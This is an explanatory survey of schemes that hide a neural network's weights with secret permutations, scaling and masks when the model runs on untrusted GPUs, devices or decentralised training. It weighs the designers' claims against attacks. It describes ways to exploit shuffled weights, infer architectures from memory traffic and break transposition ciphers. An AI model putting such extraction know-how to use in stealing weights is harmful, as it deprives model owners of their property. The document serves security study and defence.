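# Whether secret permutations and other hidden transformations can protect a model's weights

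## What is hidden, from whom, and what counts as protection

Weight obfuscation is a way to protect a neural network that its owner has to run on somebody else's hardware. Before handing over the network, the owner changes its weights with a secret, reversible operation, such as shuffling them, rescaling them or adding other numbers to them. The hardware's operator should then be able to compute with the changed weights but have no use for a stolen copy. Researchers have regularly published such schemes since 2022, many of them for language models on customers' devices, and other researchers have broken several of them.

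A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix (a rectangular table of numbers) and then passes each result through a simple fixed function called the activation. A common activation is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The numbers in the matrices are the network's weights, and they are set by training. Anyone who has all the weights and knows how the layers fit together can run the model. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a proposal for hiding weights in GPU memory, points out that a competitor with stolen weights can reuse them, fine-tune them or serve them to customers at negligible extra cost.

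Owners usually take a public pre-trained network, the base model, and train it further on private data. The result is the protected model, which many papers call the "victim model". Starting from a public base model matters for security because a thief can download it too.

### Three untrusted parties

Most of this literature treats the owner of the device that runs the model as the attacker. This could be a bank that installs a vendor's language model on its own machines, or a phone user whose app includes one. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues assume that this customer follows the protocol honestly but wants to keep the model without paying for it. The customer may scan memory, unpack the installation files, or monitor the bus between processor and GPU. The customer may also identify and download the base model, and query the protected model enough to collect labelled data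 amounting to less than 1% of its training set. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) also consider an attacker who collects data over time. If the model's owner changes the secret periodically, this attacker records each scrambled copy, or view, and analyses them all together.

When a model runs on rented GPUs, in the arrangement Jain and colleagues describe, its owner controls the virtual machine and the software in it, while the cloud company owns the server, the buses and the links between GPUs. The serving software loads the weights into GPU memory at start-up and leaves them there, unchanged, through millions of requests, so an eavesdropper can read the same data repeatedly. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that rebuilt a network without loss from bus traffic alone. Threat models differ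 on what else the operator can do. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), an overview of cloud deployment, includes rogue administrators with root privileges, who can inspect raw memory and take the weights from it. Jain and colleagues exclude them, and concede that anyone who has fully compromised the host's operating system or the layer beneath it can defeat a software-only defence.

Unlike the other parties from whom weights might be hidden, a participant in decentralised training is supposed to work on them. Volunteers pool their machines to train a model too large for any one of them, and each holds a block of consecutive layers, called a stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that a volunteer repeatedly leaves and rejoins under new names until they have held every stage. It estimates the chance of success within T rounds at roughly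 (pRT)^S, where p is the attacker's share of all machines, R is the number of copies of each stage and S is the number of stages. With a thousandth of the machines and ten copies of each stage, pRT reaches 1 after about a hundred rounds, and training runs for far longer than that.

### The trusted corner of the machine

Protection on devices usually starts with a trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Intel SGX or Arm TrustZone. A TEE is a part of the processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. It can also produce a signed statement of the code inside it, so a remote owner can check that code before sending any secrets. If the whole model ran in a TEE, the customer would never see the weights in plain form.

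A model run entirely inside protected hardware would be very slow. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, reported that the SGX processors of the time reserved 128 MB of protected memory, while the weights of VGG16, a standard image classifier, take up about 550 MB. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, reported that shielding a whole model slows it about fifty-fold. Newer GPUs also have a protected mode, but Wang and colleagues exclude it because it is not yet widely available, and Zhou and colleagues treat it as out of scope.

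Tramèr and Boneh responded by splitting the work between the TEE and an untrusted GPU, an approach called offloading. Nearly all the arithmetic in a network is matrix multiplication, which a GPU does quickly, so the TEE sends the multiplications to the GPU and does the rest itself. The activations are only about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, on one processor thread. For transformers, the design behind current language models, Wang and colleagues attribute about 66% of the operations to products with weight matrices, about 25% to products inside the attention mechanism, and below 8% to everything else. On their test machine, GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, took 23.3 seconds per input entirely inside SGX and 4.3 seconds with offloading.

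*Slalom* hid the user's input from the GPU but left the weights visible to it. Later designs added weight obfuscation. The TEE, or the owner beforehand, scrambles a weight matrix W into W′. The GPU multiplies the input X by W′ and returns the product, and the TEE then undoes the scrambling to get XW.

The TEE must be able to undo the transformation with little computation. Suppose the owner adds a full matrix R of random numbers to W. Zhou and colleagues grant that this mask gives strong security, but show that nobody uses it because the TEE must subtract XR to recover XW, and computing XR takes as much work as computing XW. For an input of l tokens, with n numbers for each, that work is proportional to n²l. Putting columns back in order, or dividing each by a constant, takes work proportional to nl, which is several hundred times less at a modest width of n = 768. Designers therefore use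 permutations, scalings and masks with a simple structure, and attackers know they use these.

### A reordered network is the same network

Permutations have a peculiarity that a newcomer can easily miss. Take a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = W₂ · σ(W₁x + b)

Here x is the input, σ the activation, b a list of constants that training also sets, and each row of W₁ holds the incoming weights of one hidden neuron. Let P be a permutation matrix, a table of zeros and ones that reorders whatever it multiplies. Reorder the hidden neurons by replacing W₁ with PW₁ and b with Pb, and reorder the next layer to match by replacing W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, where Pᵀ is the transpose of P. Then

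W₂Pᵀ · σ(PW₁x + Pb) = W₂Pᵀ · P · σ(W₁x + b) = W₂ · σ(W₁x + b)

The first step holds because σ acts on each number separately, so shuffling before or after it gives the same result. The second holds because Pᵀ reverses the shuffle, so PᵀP cancels. The two versions therefore give the same output for every input. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), which uses this fact to merge separately trained networks, credits the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. The same holds for deeper networks, with a separate permutation for each hidden layer, and *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) extends this to convolutional networks and transformers.

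Three hidden neurons are enough to show this. Let the input be x = (3, 1), σ be ReLU, and b be zero, and let P put the neurons in the order third, first, second.

| Version of the network | Rows of the first matrix | Hidden values | Second matrix | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, −1) | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, −1 | 3 |
| Both layers reordered | (1, −1), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2, 3, 1 | −1, 1, 2 | 3 |
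| Only the first layer reordered | (1, −1), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, −1 | 7 |

A thief who copies the network with both layers reordered has a working model without knowing or needing P. Shuffling every layer consistently therefore gives no protection if the thief gets all the layers, no matter how many possible shuffles there are.

If only the first layer is reordered, the two matrices no longer fit together and the thief gets the wrong answer. A secret permutation can help only when the thief can't access the step that undoes it. In an on-device scheme, the TEE performs that step. The GPU multiplies by PW₁ and returns 2, 3, 1. The TEE, which stores P, restores the order 3, 1, 2, applies ReLU, and prepares the input for the next layer.

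If the TEE sends the list 3, 1, 2 back to the GPU undisguised, the device's owner can compare it with 2, 3, 1 and work out P. So the TEE has to disguise what it sends. Wang and colleagues, like others, use a method that *Slalom* also relied on: the TEE adds a list of random numbers to the input, has the GPU multiply the sum, and subtracts the random list's product, which it computed in advance. The rest of the argument assumes that this disguise works and that the thief has only the scrambled weights.

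With three neurons, the thief's problem is easy. There are six possible orders, and for the input (3, 1) they give the outputs 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. The thief enters (3, 1) into the deployed model, gets 3, and knows the order. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and the number of orders grows factorially, so trying every order is infeasible. The example still shows what an attack needs, which is a set of candidate alignments (ways of matching scrambled columns to original ones) and some outside information that distinguishes right ones from wrong ones.

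The formulas above put the input to the right of the matrix, so each neuron's incoming weights form a row. Most papers on offloading write the product as XW, with the input on the left, so those weights form a column. "Permuting the columns" in those papers is the same operation as reordering the rows of W₁ here.

The test of what is withheld also applies to the other two parties. *CloakLM* scatters and reorders the pieces of a model in GPU memory and keeps the map from logical to physical addresses secret in the owner's virtual machine. An attacker who can read the map can reassemble the model. In decentralised training, no volunteer has all the stages at once, and Long and colleagues aim to prevent stages that a volunteer collects at different times from fitting together, just as the two matrices in the bottom row of the table do not fit together.

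A secret key is a value, such as the permutation P, that the owner draws at random and can replace if it leaks. A secret design is the method itself, such as permuting columns. Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of cryptography, is that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything except the key.

### What a thief wants

A scheme is not secure just because nobody can recover the original weights. The reordered network has different matrices from the original, but it is just as valuable.

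*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes several aims an attacker might have. Exact extraction means recovering the same weights. An attacker who can only query the model cannot do this for many networks, because reordering the neurons does not change the outputs, and neither does multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Functionally equivalent extraction means getting a network that gives the same output as the original on every input. Most thieves would settle for one of two weaker kinds of imitation. A copy has high fidelity if it agrees with the original on realistic inputs, including where the original is wrong, and high task accuracy if it performs the task well.

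An imitation can match the original model only up to a point. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study whose attacker had all the training data and settings, yet got a copy that agreed with the original at most 93.4% of the time, because training is partly random. The remaining 6.6% may matter to an attacker who wants to find inputs that fool the original, but probably not to one who wants to stop paying for it.

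In work on protected devices, Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the accuracy of the attacker's copy, called a surrogate model, falls short of the protected model's on a test set by no more than a small tolerance. The attacker does not have to recover the true permutation, scaling factors or even weights. An argument that an attacker cannot determine the secret exactly is therefore incomplete unless it also shows that an approximate answer is useless.

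### The two baselines

Researchers place a scheme between two baselines. In the white-box baseline, the owner hides nothing and the attacker copies the plain weights. In the black-box baseline, the whole model sits inside the TEE, and the attacker has only the answers to a limited number of queries and public material, including the base model. Wang and colleagues measured both baselines with an attacker who trained on less than 1% as much data as the owner had.

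| Protected model and task | White-box surrogate | Black-box surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, sorting images into 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 92.76% | 44.08% |
| BERT-Base, spotting duplicate questions (QQP) | 90.80% | 75.36% |
| GPT2-Base, positive or negative review (SST-2) | 91.28% | 48.85% |
| GPT2-XL, positive or negative review (SST-2) | 94.95% | 66.97% |

The best a scheme can do is reduce the attacker to the black-box figure. Scrambling weights cannot push the attacker lower, because a customer who is allowed to use the model can also query it, record the answers and train a copy on them, just as they could if the model had never left the owner's server. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues therefore don't try to stop this kind of copying, and *SpliTEE* (2026), a scheme for servers that combine a TEE with GPUs, also puts it out of scope. Query limits, contracts and monitoring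 are separate measures that may help against it.

The black-box figure depends on the attacker's budget and on the task. A customer who can afford more queries should do better. An accuracy of 48.85% on a question with two possible answers is no better than chance, while on duplicate questions even perfect shielding leaves the attacker with a copy that is right three times in four. Papers often report an attack as a multiple of the black-box accuracy, but these multiples do not carry over to other models and tasks. The white-box attacker scored 1.70 times the black-box figure on average for Wang and colleagues and 4.24 times for Zhang and colleagues, who tested different models on different tasks.

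For the other two parties, protection is measured in money or computing time. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, from Pluralis, the company where Long and colleagues work, sets the threshold at the computing power needed to train the model. No participant or group of participants should be able to get the full weights without using more than that.

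## The case that a secret permutation is enough

A vendor whose model runs on a customer's machine wants the customer to be no better able to copy it than someone with only black-box access, without slowing the model. Older schemes ran a few layers in the TEE and left the rest on the GPU in plain form. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, tested two such schemes on language models, one hiding the first transformer layer and one the last. Their attacker copied the exposed layers and retrained the whole model with less than 1% of the owner's data. The copies were on average 1.81 and 1.73 times as accurate as a black-box copy, compared with 2.50 times for a model with no protection. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the TEE's speed, which lets it protect only a few layers if it has to compute them. They propose that the TEE instead keep a small secret about every layer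 and leave the multiplication by weights to the GPU.

### Locking and unlocking a layer

Before delivery, the owner draws a random permutation matrix Pᵢ for each transformer layer i. The first half of the layer, called attention, multiplies the input X by three weight matrices, W_q, W_k and W_v, and multiplies a later result by a fourth, W_o. The owner replaces them with

W_q′ = PᵢᵀW_q,  W_k′ = PᵢᵀW_k,  W_v′ = PᵢᵀW_v,  W_o′ = W_oPᵢ

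and gives the device only the new matrices. If the input reaches the GPU with its columns in the matching order, as XPᵢ, the shuffles cancel:

XPᵢ · PᵢᵀW_q = XW_q

The GPU then computes attention on the correct numbers, and the last matrix leaves the output in the order Pᵢ. If the input arrives in any other order, the GPU multiplies its numbers by the wrong weights. Li and colleagues call the weights "locked" and an input in the right order "authorized".

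Each layer has its own order, so only the TEE can convert the data from one layer's order to the next. It does this in the second half of the layer, the feed-forward block, which consists of a matrix W_a, an activation and another matrix W_b.

1. The GPU multiplies by W_a, which the owner has also locked, applies the activation, and passes the result, a, to the TEE.
2. The TEE adds fresh random numbers m, puts the columns in the next layer's order, and sends back (a + m)Pᵢ₊₁.
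3. The GPU multiplies this by the locked matrix Pᵢ₊₁ᵀW_b, which gives aW_b + mW_b.
4. The TEE subtracts mW_b, which it or the owner computed in advance. It puts the result in the order Pᵢ₊₁, adds the data that bypassed the feed-forward block (after converting it from Pᵢ to Pᵢ₊₁), and normalises the sum.

Both disguises in step 2 are necessary because the customer can see a. Shuffling alone would reveal the order, as in the three-neuron example. If the TEE sent a + m without shuffling, the customer could subtract a and get m. The chain starts and ends with the ordinary order, so the model still takes normal input and gives normal output.

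Later papers write this lock as W′ = WP. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is the same operation with the matrices transposed.

Undoing a permutation only requires moving nl numbers in memory, while the GPU's product takes n²l multiplications. Li and colleagues counted all the arithmetic their scheme adds inside the TEE and got 0.07% of the total for RoBERTa, a mid-sized language model, and 0.01% for LLaMA2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. The rival schemes they tested needed between 3% and 38%. The locked models' accuracy stayed within 0.02 percentage points of the originals'.

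These are counts of operations, and Li and colleagues concede that they did not systematically measure running time. Sending data between the TEE and the GPU also takes time. Zhou and colleagues built a prototype that combines a permutation with scaling and two kinds of mask, and ran one block of BERT-Base, another mid-sized language model, through it. The run took 856 milliseconds, including 5 for the GPU's multiplications, 321 for transfers and 467 for undoing the disguise. Their prototype runs Python inside the TEE, so a commercial product could be much faster, but the operation counts clearly leave out most of the running time.

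### Scaling and masks

A permutation moves the weights without changing them. Soter, a design from 2022, changes the numbers instead. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, the owner multiplies a layer's weights by a secret number μ, which changes periodically, and the TEE divides the GPU's answer by μ:

W′ = μW,  XW = XW′ / μ

The division takes O(nl) operations, as does undoing a permutation. In the version of Soter that Li and colleagues tested, the TEE also ran a randomly chosen fifth of the layers, so Soter does not rely on scaling alone.

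Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *ShadowNet*, combined scaling, masks and a permutation to protect image-recognition networks on phones. Each weight column wᵢ gets its own secret multiplier λᵢ and a random mask column f:

wᵢ′ = λᵢwᵢ + f

To spare the TEE the work of computing Xf, Sun and colleagues have the GPU compute it as well. They draw a small pool of mask columns, use each of them for several weight columns, add the pool itself to the matrix as extra columns, and shuffle everything. The GPU multiplies all the columns without knowing which are weights and which are masks. The TEE knows the order, the multipliers and the mask behind each column, so it picks out the two answers it needs and computes

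Xwᵢ = (Xwᵢ′ − Xf) / λᵢ

Suppose the true answer Xwᵢ is 4, the multiplier is 3 and the mask's product is 5. The GPU returns 3 × 4 + 5 = 17 in one position and 5 in another, and the TEE recovers (17 − 5) / 3 = 4. By default, 64 weight columns share 12 masks, so the layer grows to 76 columns and the GPU does about a fifth more work. The TEE's work stays at O(nl).

On a phone development board, this protection added 0.6 to 1.6 times the original running time, depending on the network. It slowed a demonstration app using MobileNet, a small image classifier, from six images per second to two and a half. Much of the delay came from loading fresh random numbers to hide the inputs, which took about 200 milliseconds per image. Accuracy fell by around 1% because the method rounds all weights and inputs to integers.

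Wang and colleagues put these designs and three others from 2024 into a common notation. For each design, the TEE does O(nl) work to undo the disguise.

| Design | What the GPU holds | What the TEE keeps secret |
|---|---|---|
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffled weights | A different permutation for each layer |
| KV-Shield | Shuffled weights | A permutation |
| CoreGuard | Shuffled weights | One permutation for all layers |
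| Soter | Weights times one number | The number, which changes periodically |
| Tempo | Scaled and shuffled weights | A list of multipliers and a permutation |
| ShadowNet | Scaled and masked columns, shuffled together with the masks | The multipliers, the permutation and which mask belongs to which column |

### Counting the possible secrets

The designers' main security argument is that there are too many possible secrets to try. The columns of a matrix can be arranged in n! ways, where n is the number of columns. That is 3,628,800 arrangements for ten columns and about 10¹⁸⁸⁴ for the 768 columns of a mid-sized language model. A binary key with that many possible values would be about 6,260 bits long, while the longest standard AES keys have 256. Li and colleagues put the chance of guessing a layer's permutation at 1 in n!, note that n is usually above 512 and is 4,096 in LLaMA, and call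 recovery impossible. But that is the chance of getting the whole order right in one blind guess, and a thief who can check columns one at a time has far fewer possibilities to test.

Sun and colleagues make a more careful version of the argument. For each scrambled matrix, they define a "feasible set" of all the original matrices that some choice of secrets would turn into the scrambled one. They prove that a customer who sees everything outside the TEE cannot tell which member of the set is the real one. For a layer with 16 columns, the smallest in their tests, they put the size of the set at around 2²⁶⁸. Sixteen columns can be ordered in only about 2⁴⁴ ways, so most of that number comes from the multipliers and masks.

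The proof holds only if the members of the feasible set were equally likely before the customer saw the scrambled matrix, because otherwise they are not equally likely afterward. A thief who already has some idea of what the weights look like can rank the candidates, and the size of the set then matters much less.

Similar counts appear in work that is mainly about the privacy of users' prompts. *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol*, or STIP (Yuan, Zhang and Li, 2023), describes a developer who rents a cloud server to run a model. The developer shuffles all the weight matrices, uploads them, and gives each user two permutations, one for the input to the first layer and one for the output of the last. The user shuffles the list of numbers that represents the prompt, sends it to the cloud, and puts the answer back in order. Yuan and colleagues count d! possibilities for the user's data, where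 d is the model's width. They also claim to protect the weights, and count (d!)³ᴸ possibilities for a model with L layers, because each layer has three further permutations that only the developer knows.

The second count greatly overstates the protection. Those three permutations cancel inside each layer, just as they do in a small network with both layers reordered, so nobody needs to know them to run the model. Anyone who has the shuffled weights needs only the two permutations that every user receives and the small module on the user's device that turns words into numbers. Yuan and colleagues consider a cloud company that poses as a user to get these, and conclude that the weights would still be safe. The company would not know the original matrices, but it would have a working copy of the model.

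Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PermLLM*, apply permutations to the data passing through the model. The model's owner puts intermediate results in random order, and the user's computer evaluates activations and similar functions on them, because these functions are slow to compute under encryption. Zheng and colleagues count more than 2¹¹⁷ possible orders for one kind of intermediate result and more than 2⁴³²⁵⁰ for lists of 4,096 numbers. They hide the weights by adding random numbers about a hundred times larger than the weights, so these counts don't support a scheme that hides weights by shuffling them. They call their reliance on shuffled data a "non-standard security assumption" and do not claim a proof of perfect secrecy.

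### What the scrambled weights are worth on their own

Designers also give an attacker the scrambled weights and measure how good a copy the attacker can make. Li and colleagues did this for five language models on several tasks each, twenty combinations in all. The attacker loaded the locked weights into a new model with the same architecture and trained all of it on a small labelled dataset. The resulting copies were on average 1.01 times as accurate as black-box copies. With more data, they still did at best about as well as black-box copies trained on the same amount. Locking only the first layer let the attacker reach 1.80 times the black-box accuracy, so the good result depends on locking every layer.

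They also tried an attacker who knows how the scheme works. This attacker does not need to find W_b and the permutation Pᵢ₊₁ separately, because a single matrix equal to their product would replace both and make the TEE unnecessary. So the attacker copies and freezes everything else, gives that matrix and the normalisation step fresh values, and trains only those.

| Protected model and task | Plain weights | Locked weights, then training | Relearning the TEE's step | Black-box |
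|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, positive or negative review (SST-2) | 94.03% | 70.76% | 78.12% | 75.80% |
| RoBERTa, whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 87.77% | 32.82% | 45.40% | 41.69% |
| LLaMA2-7B, questions about a text (SQuAD) | 68.34% | 6.91% | 4.91% | 4.51% |
| LLaMA2-7B, school mathematics (GSM8k) | 42.68% | 0.47% | 5.29% | 1.04% |

The relearning attack beats the black-box copy in every row, but by at most about four percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute the small margin to how much the attacker has to relearn, about a third of the network's parameters. This explanation is plausible for an attacker with little data who starts from fresh values, but it would be weaker for one with a good first guess at W_b.

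The TransLinkGuard paper tested the rival scheme ShadowNet more harshly. Following earlier work, it let the attacker start from already decoded weights, and the copies reached 2.23 times the black-box accuracy, close to the 2.50 for plain weights. The comparison that supports TransLinkGuard therefore also shows how much a scheme's score depends on whether the attacker tries to undo the disguise.

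Sun and colleagues had reported a much better result for ShadowNet. They protected a small image classifier that was 81.6% accurate and gave an attacker 10,000 queries. Without any weights, the attacker's copy reached 36.6%. When the attacker put the scrambled weights into the copy, froze them and trained the remaining parts, the copy reached 31.1%, which was worse than the 36.2% it reached with frozen random numbers instead. With a second attack, which trains on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled images, the scrambled weights gave 92.3% and random ones 92.4%. Sun and colleagues concluded that the scrambled weights contain no useful information about the originals. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the weights are useless to an attacker who leaves them scrambled.

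To test STIP, Yuan and colleagues prompted a shuffled version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters with "I'm a language model," and got unrelated words and fragments, beginning with "examines Blazers". They also measured the statistical dependence between the original and transformed weights, on a scale where zero means none. Shuffling scored 0.062, while multiplying the weights by random matrices scored 0.76. The shuffled score is low because the weights have changed position, but the shuffled matrix still contains all the original numbers.

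Zhou and colleagues, who were trying to break the schemes, ran the widest test of this kind. They scrambled four models, including two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models, in six ways. These ranged from a permutation alone to a combination of permutation, scaling and two masks, and included ArrowCloak, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose. Across ten combinations of model and task, surrogates that started from the scrambled weights averaged between 39.6% and 41.1% accuracy, depending on the scheme. The permutation alone gave 41.0%. The black-box baseline averaged 62.5% and the white-box baseline 91.1%.

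An average of 40% is about what blind guessing would produce if the answers were equally common, because six of the ten combinations have two possible answers, three have three, and one has a hundred. The scrambled weights had evidently lost whatever the model had learned. Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to a "destructive initialization" for the surrogate, worse than starting from the base model, which suggests that they trained it further. Elsewhere they label the same figures as those of the exposed, obfuscated model. If they did not train it, the comparison with the black-box copy is uneven, because that copy was trained. They also ran each combination only once. None of this makes it likely that a thief could profit from using the weights unaltered, which Zhou and colleagues themselves regard as the naive attack.

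### The attackers the designers have in mind

Li and colleagues defend against the device's owner, who can read all the weights on the GPU, work out the model's architecture, and train on the small labelled dataset used in their tests. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the phone's operating system and sees every task sent to the GPU. Both groups exclude side-channel attacks, which infer a TEE's secrets from indirect traces such as timing. Neither defence depends on keeping the method secret. Li and colleagues test an attacker who understands the scheme, and Sun and colleagues have published their code. Both schemes therefore meet Kerckhoffs's standard, because the secret is a key that the model's owner can replace.

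Sun and colleagues conjecture that an attacker who sees the scrambled weights needs about as many queries as one who sees nothing. They cite the size of the feasible set and the experiment with frozen weights as support, but do not prove the conjecture.

STIP and PermLLM both assume that every party follows the agreed procedure, though each may try to learn what it can from the messages it receives. STIP also requires that the developer and the cloud company do not work together. PermLLM relies on a third party that prepares random numbers and permutations in advance and must not pass them on.

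Neither Li and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues give their attacker a public base model. The black-box attacker in the TransLinkGuard tests knows the model's architecture but nothing about its weights. Yet two of the models in those tests, RoBERTa and LLaMA2-7B, have public versions. A thief who downloads the version the vendor started from already has a similar set of columns in the right order.

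## The case that a hidden design is not security

Besides the keys that Li and colleagues and Sun and colleagues rely on, a vendor could hide how its model is built or which operations it uses to scramble the weights. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) uses "security by obscurity" to mean the idea that hiding how a system works protects it from attack. Security researchers have argued against that idea for decades, often under pressure from industry to accept it.

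### The rule and the reasons for it

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could rely on for years. The cipher must be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically. Its design must not need to be secret, so that no harm is done if the enemy captures it. The correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like. The other three requirements concern convenience, such as being easy to carry.

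Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the tables, dictionaries and devices that a cipher needs, not the key. An army has to give these to many officers, and it may lose them whenever one of those officers fights in a battle, even if every officer is loyal. He wanted the French war ministry to replace its secret code dictionary with a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

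He also thought that people who never try to break ciphers trust bad ones. He complained that professors were recommending systems that an experienced codebreaker would solve in under an hour, partly because there was so little serious work on codebreaking. In one of his stories, an enciphered dispatch reaches the ministry on a Sunday, when the officer in charge of ciphers is away. The minister asks his son, who is also an officer, to try it without the key, and the son deciphers it in a few hours.

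Shannon put the rule into mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He assumed that the enemy "knows the system being used", meaning every transformation the sender might apply and the probability of each, and lacks only the sender's choice. He acknowledged that real codebreakers often don't know what kind of cipher they face, but argued that a designer must expect the enemy to find out eventually, which makes the assumption cautious at first and realistic in the long run. He added that if the enemy is unsure which of several ciphers the sender used, that choice can count as part of the key.

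Shannon's second answer gives a way to measure how much security a hidden design adds. Hiding which of eight equally likely designs is in use adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits to the key. Zhou and colleagues show that the weight transformations in the schemes they surveyed all come from four operations: permutation, scaling, adding a mask with few non-zero entries, and adding a mask that is the product of two narrow matrices. A vendor has sixteen ways to choose which of the four to include, so hiding its choice adds at most 4 bits, while a secret permutation of 768 columns is a key of thousands of bits. A vendor can also replace a leaked key at once, but has to invent a new design if the old one leaks.

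### What a secret architecture hides

A model's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how wide they are, what each one computes and how they connect. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists only two things that a thief who has the weights still needs to run the model. One is computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The other is the architecture, which RAND says the thief might infer from the structure of the weights.

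Much of that inference is easy. Each matrix has to fit the next, so their shapes reveal the widths of the layers and most of their order. In a language model of width 768, a matrix of 768 by 3,072 followed by one of 3,072 by 768 is almost certainly a feed-forward block. The shapes don't reveal every choice. Attention, for example, splits its numbers into groups called heads, and a matrix is 768 by 768 whether the model uses twelve heads of 64 numbers or eight heads of 96. But the thief can try both and see which one produces sensible text.

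An attacker who can't read the weights can still learn a lot by watching how the computer uses its memory. *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, by Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, describes an attack on image classifiers by Hua, Zhang and Suh. The attacker owns the machine and can see which memory addresses the processor reads and writes, and when, but can't see inside the processor.

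1. Each layer writes its results to memory and the next layer reads them. When the processor first reads an address that a layer has just written, the attacker knows that a new layer has begun.
2. The attacker counts the addresses used in each stretch, which gives the size of the layer's input, its output and its weights.
3. These sizes are products of whole numbers. An output has width² × depth numbers, and the weights number filter width² × input depth × output depth, where a filter is the small window that the layer slides over the image. The attacker lists every combination that fits.
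4. The attacker trains a network on each remaining plan and keeps the most accurate.

Suppose the input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, and the attacker counts 500 weights and 2,880 outputs in the first layer. The input depth is 1, so filter width² × output depth must be 500. That allows filters of width 1, 2, 5 or 10, with output depths of 500, 125, 20 or 5 respectively. Dividing 2,880 by the output depth must give a square number, which rules out depths of 500 and 125. The layer therefore has either twenty filters of width 5 or five filters of width 10.

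Liu and colleagues simulated the memory traffic of four small networks with four, five, seven and eight layers. The attack left 4, 6, 1 and 8 possible architectures respectively, so at most 3 bits of Shannon entropy remained for each network. Because the traces were simulated and the method relies on equations for image networks, the figures are weak evidence of how many candidates the attack would leave for a large language model.

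Liu and colleagues propose a defence in which the processor shuffles the addresses it uses around each layer boundary, randomises the memory layout and adds dummy accesses. They report that the attack becomes exponentially harder, while the extra memory traffic does not grow with the number of layers. This is probably the strongest argument for a secret architecture, and the defence's security depends on a key. The shuffling method is public, and the processor can draw a new random order for each shuffle.

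An attacker who owns a device that runs scrambled weights can read the shapes of the matrices directly. If the vendor fine-tuned a public model, the attacker can identify that model with fingerprinting techniques, which recognise a model by its distinctive traits. Zhou and colleagues assume their attacker can do this and call the techniques standard. Once the attacker knows the base model, they also know its architecture, which is public.

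People can leak an architecture as well, which is the worry Kerckhoffs had about officers with code dictionaries. RAND points out that an architecture is far smaller than the weights, small enough for an engineer to carry out in their head, and that many more people need to know it, including researchers who improve the model and engineers who make it run faster. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), adds that outsiders may be able to work out part of an architecture from published benchmark results or from a model's outputs and response times. Experts at the study's workshop said that some of the field's most important ideas, such as the attention mechanism, are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

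If a model's architecture leaks, its owner can't replace it without training another model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

Some design secrets are much harder to discover. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a subtle training trick that leaves no obvious signature in the finished model. A company has good reason to guard such a trick, because a rival could use it to build many later models. But hiding it doesn't stop a thief from running stolen weights, because the thief doesn't need to know how the owner trained them.

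### A shuffle as a weak cipher

These objections don't apply to a secret permutation in a published scheme, because the permutation is a key. If it still protects the weights poorly, it must fail Kerckhoffs's requirement that a cipher be unbreakable in practice.

Codebreakers have long experience with the same operation on text. In a transposition cipher, the sender writes a message in rows, puts the columns in a secret order, and sends the result. The key is the order. Here is the message "The queen leaves at four" in rows of five:

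| Original rows | Rows after the columns are shuffled |
|---|---|
| T H E Q U | Q T U E H |
| E E N L E | L E E N E |
| A V E S A | S A A E V |
| T F O U R | U T R O F |

The codebreaker counts twenty letters and tries rows of five. The first row contains a Q, and in English a U nearly always follows Q. The row's only U is in the third column, so the codebreaker moves that column right after the first and reads QU, LE, SA and UR down the rows. All four are ordinary pairs of letters, so the guess is probably right. With those two columns joined, only 24 of the 120 possible orders remain. Kerckhoffs used the same clue, and added that the frequency of E shows at once that the sender has only moved the letters around.

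Some regularities in a text survive shuffling and reveal its original order. Letter counts also survive, but Shannon notes that they cannot reveal the order, because every order gives the same counts.

A shuffled weight matrix keeps a great deal as well. Every column still contains the same numbers, so it has the same length and makes the same angle with every other column. Some quantities don't depend on the shuffle at all. If W is the weight matrix and P the permutation, then

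(WP)(WP)ᵀ = WPPᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

because PPᵀ cancels. A thief who multiplies the shuffled matrix by its own transpose gets exactly what the owner would get from the original. Multiplying each column by a secret number changes its length, but Zhou and colleagues point out that its direction survives.

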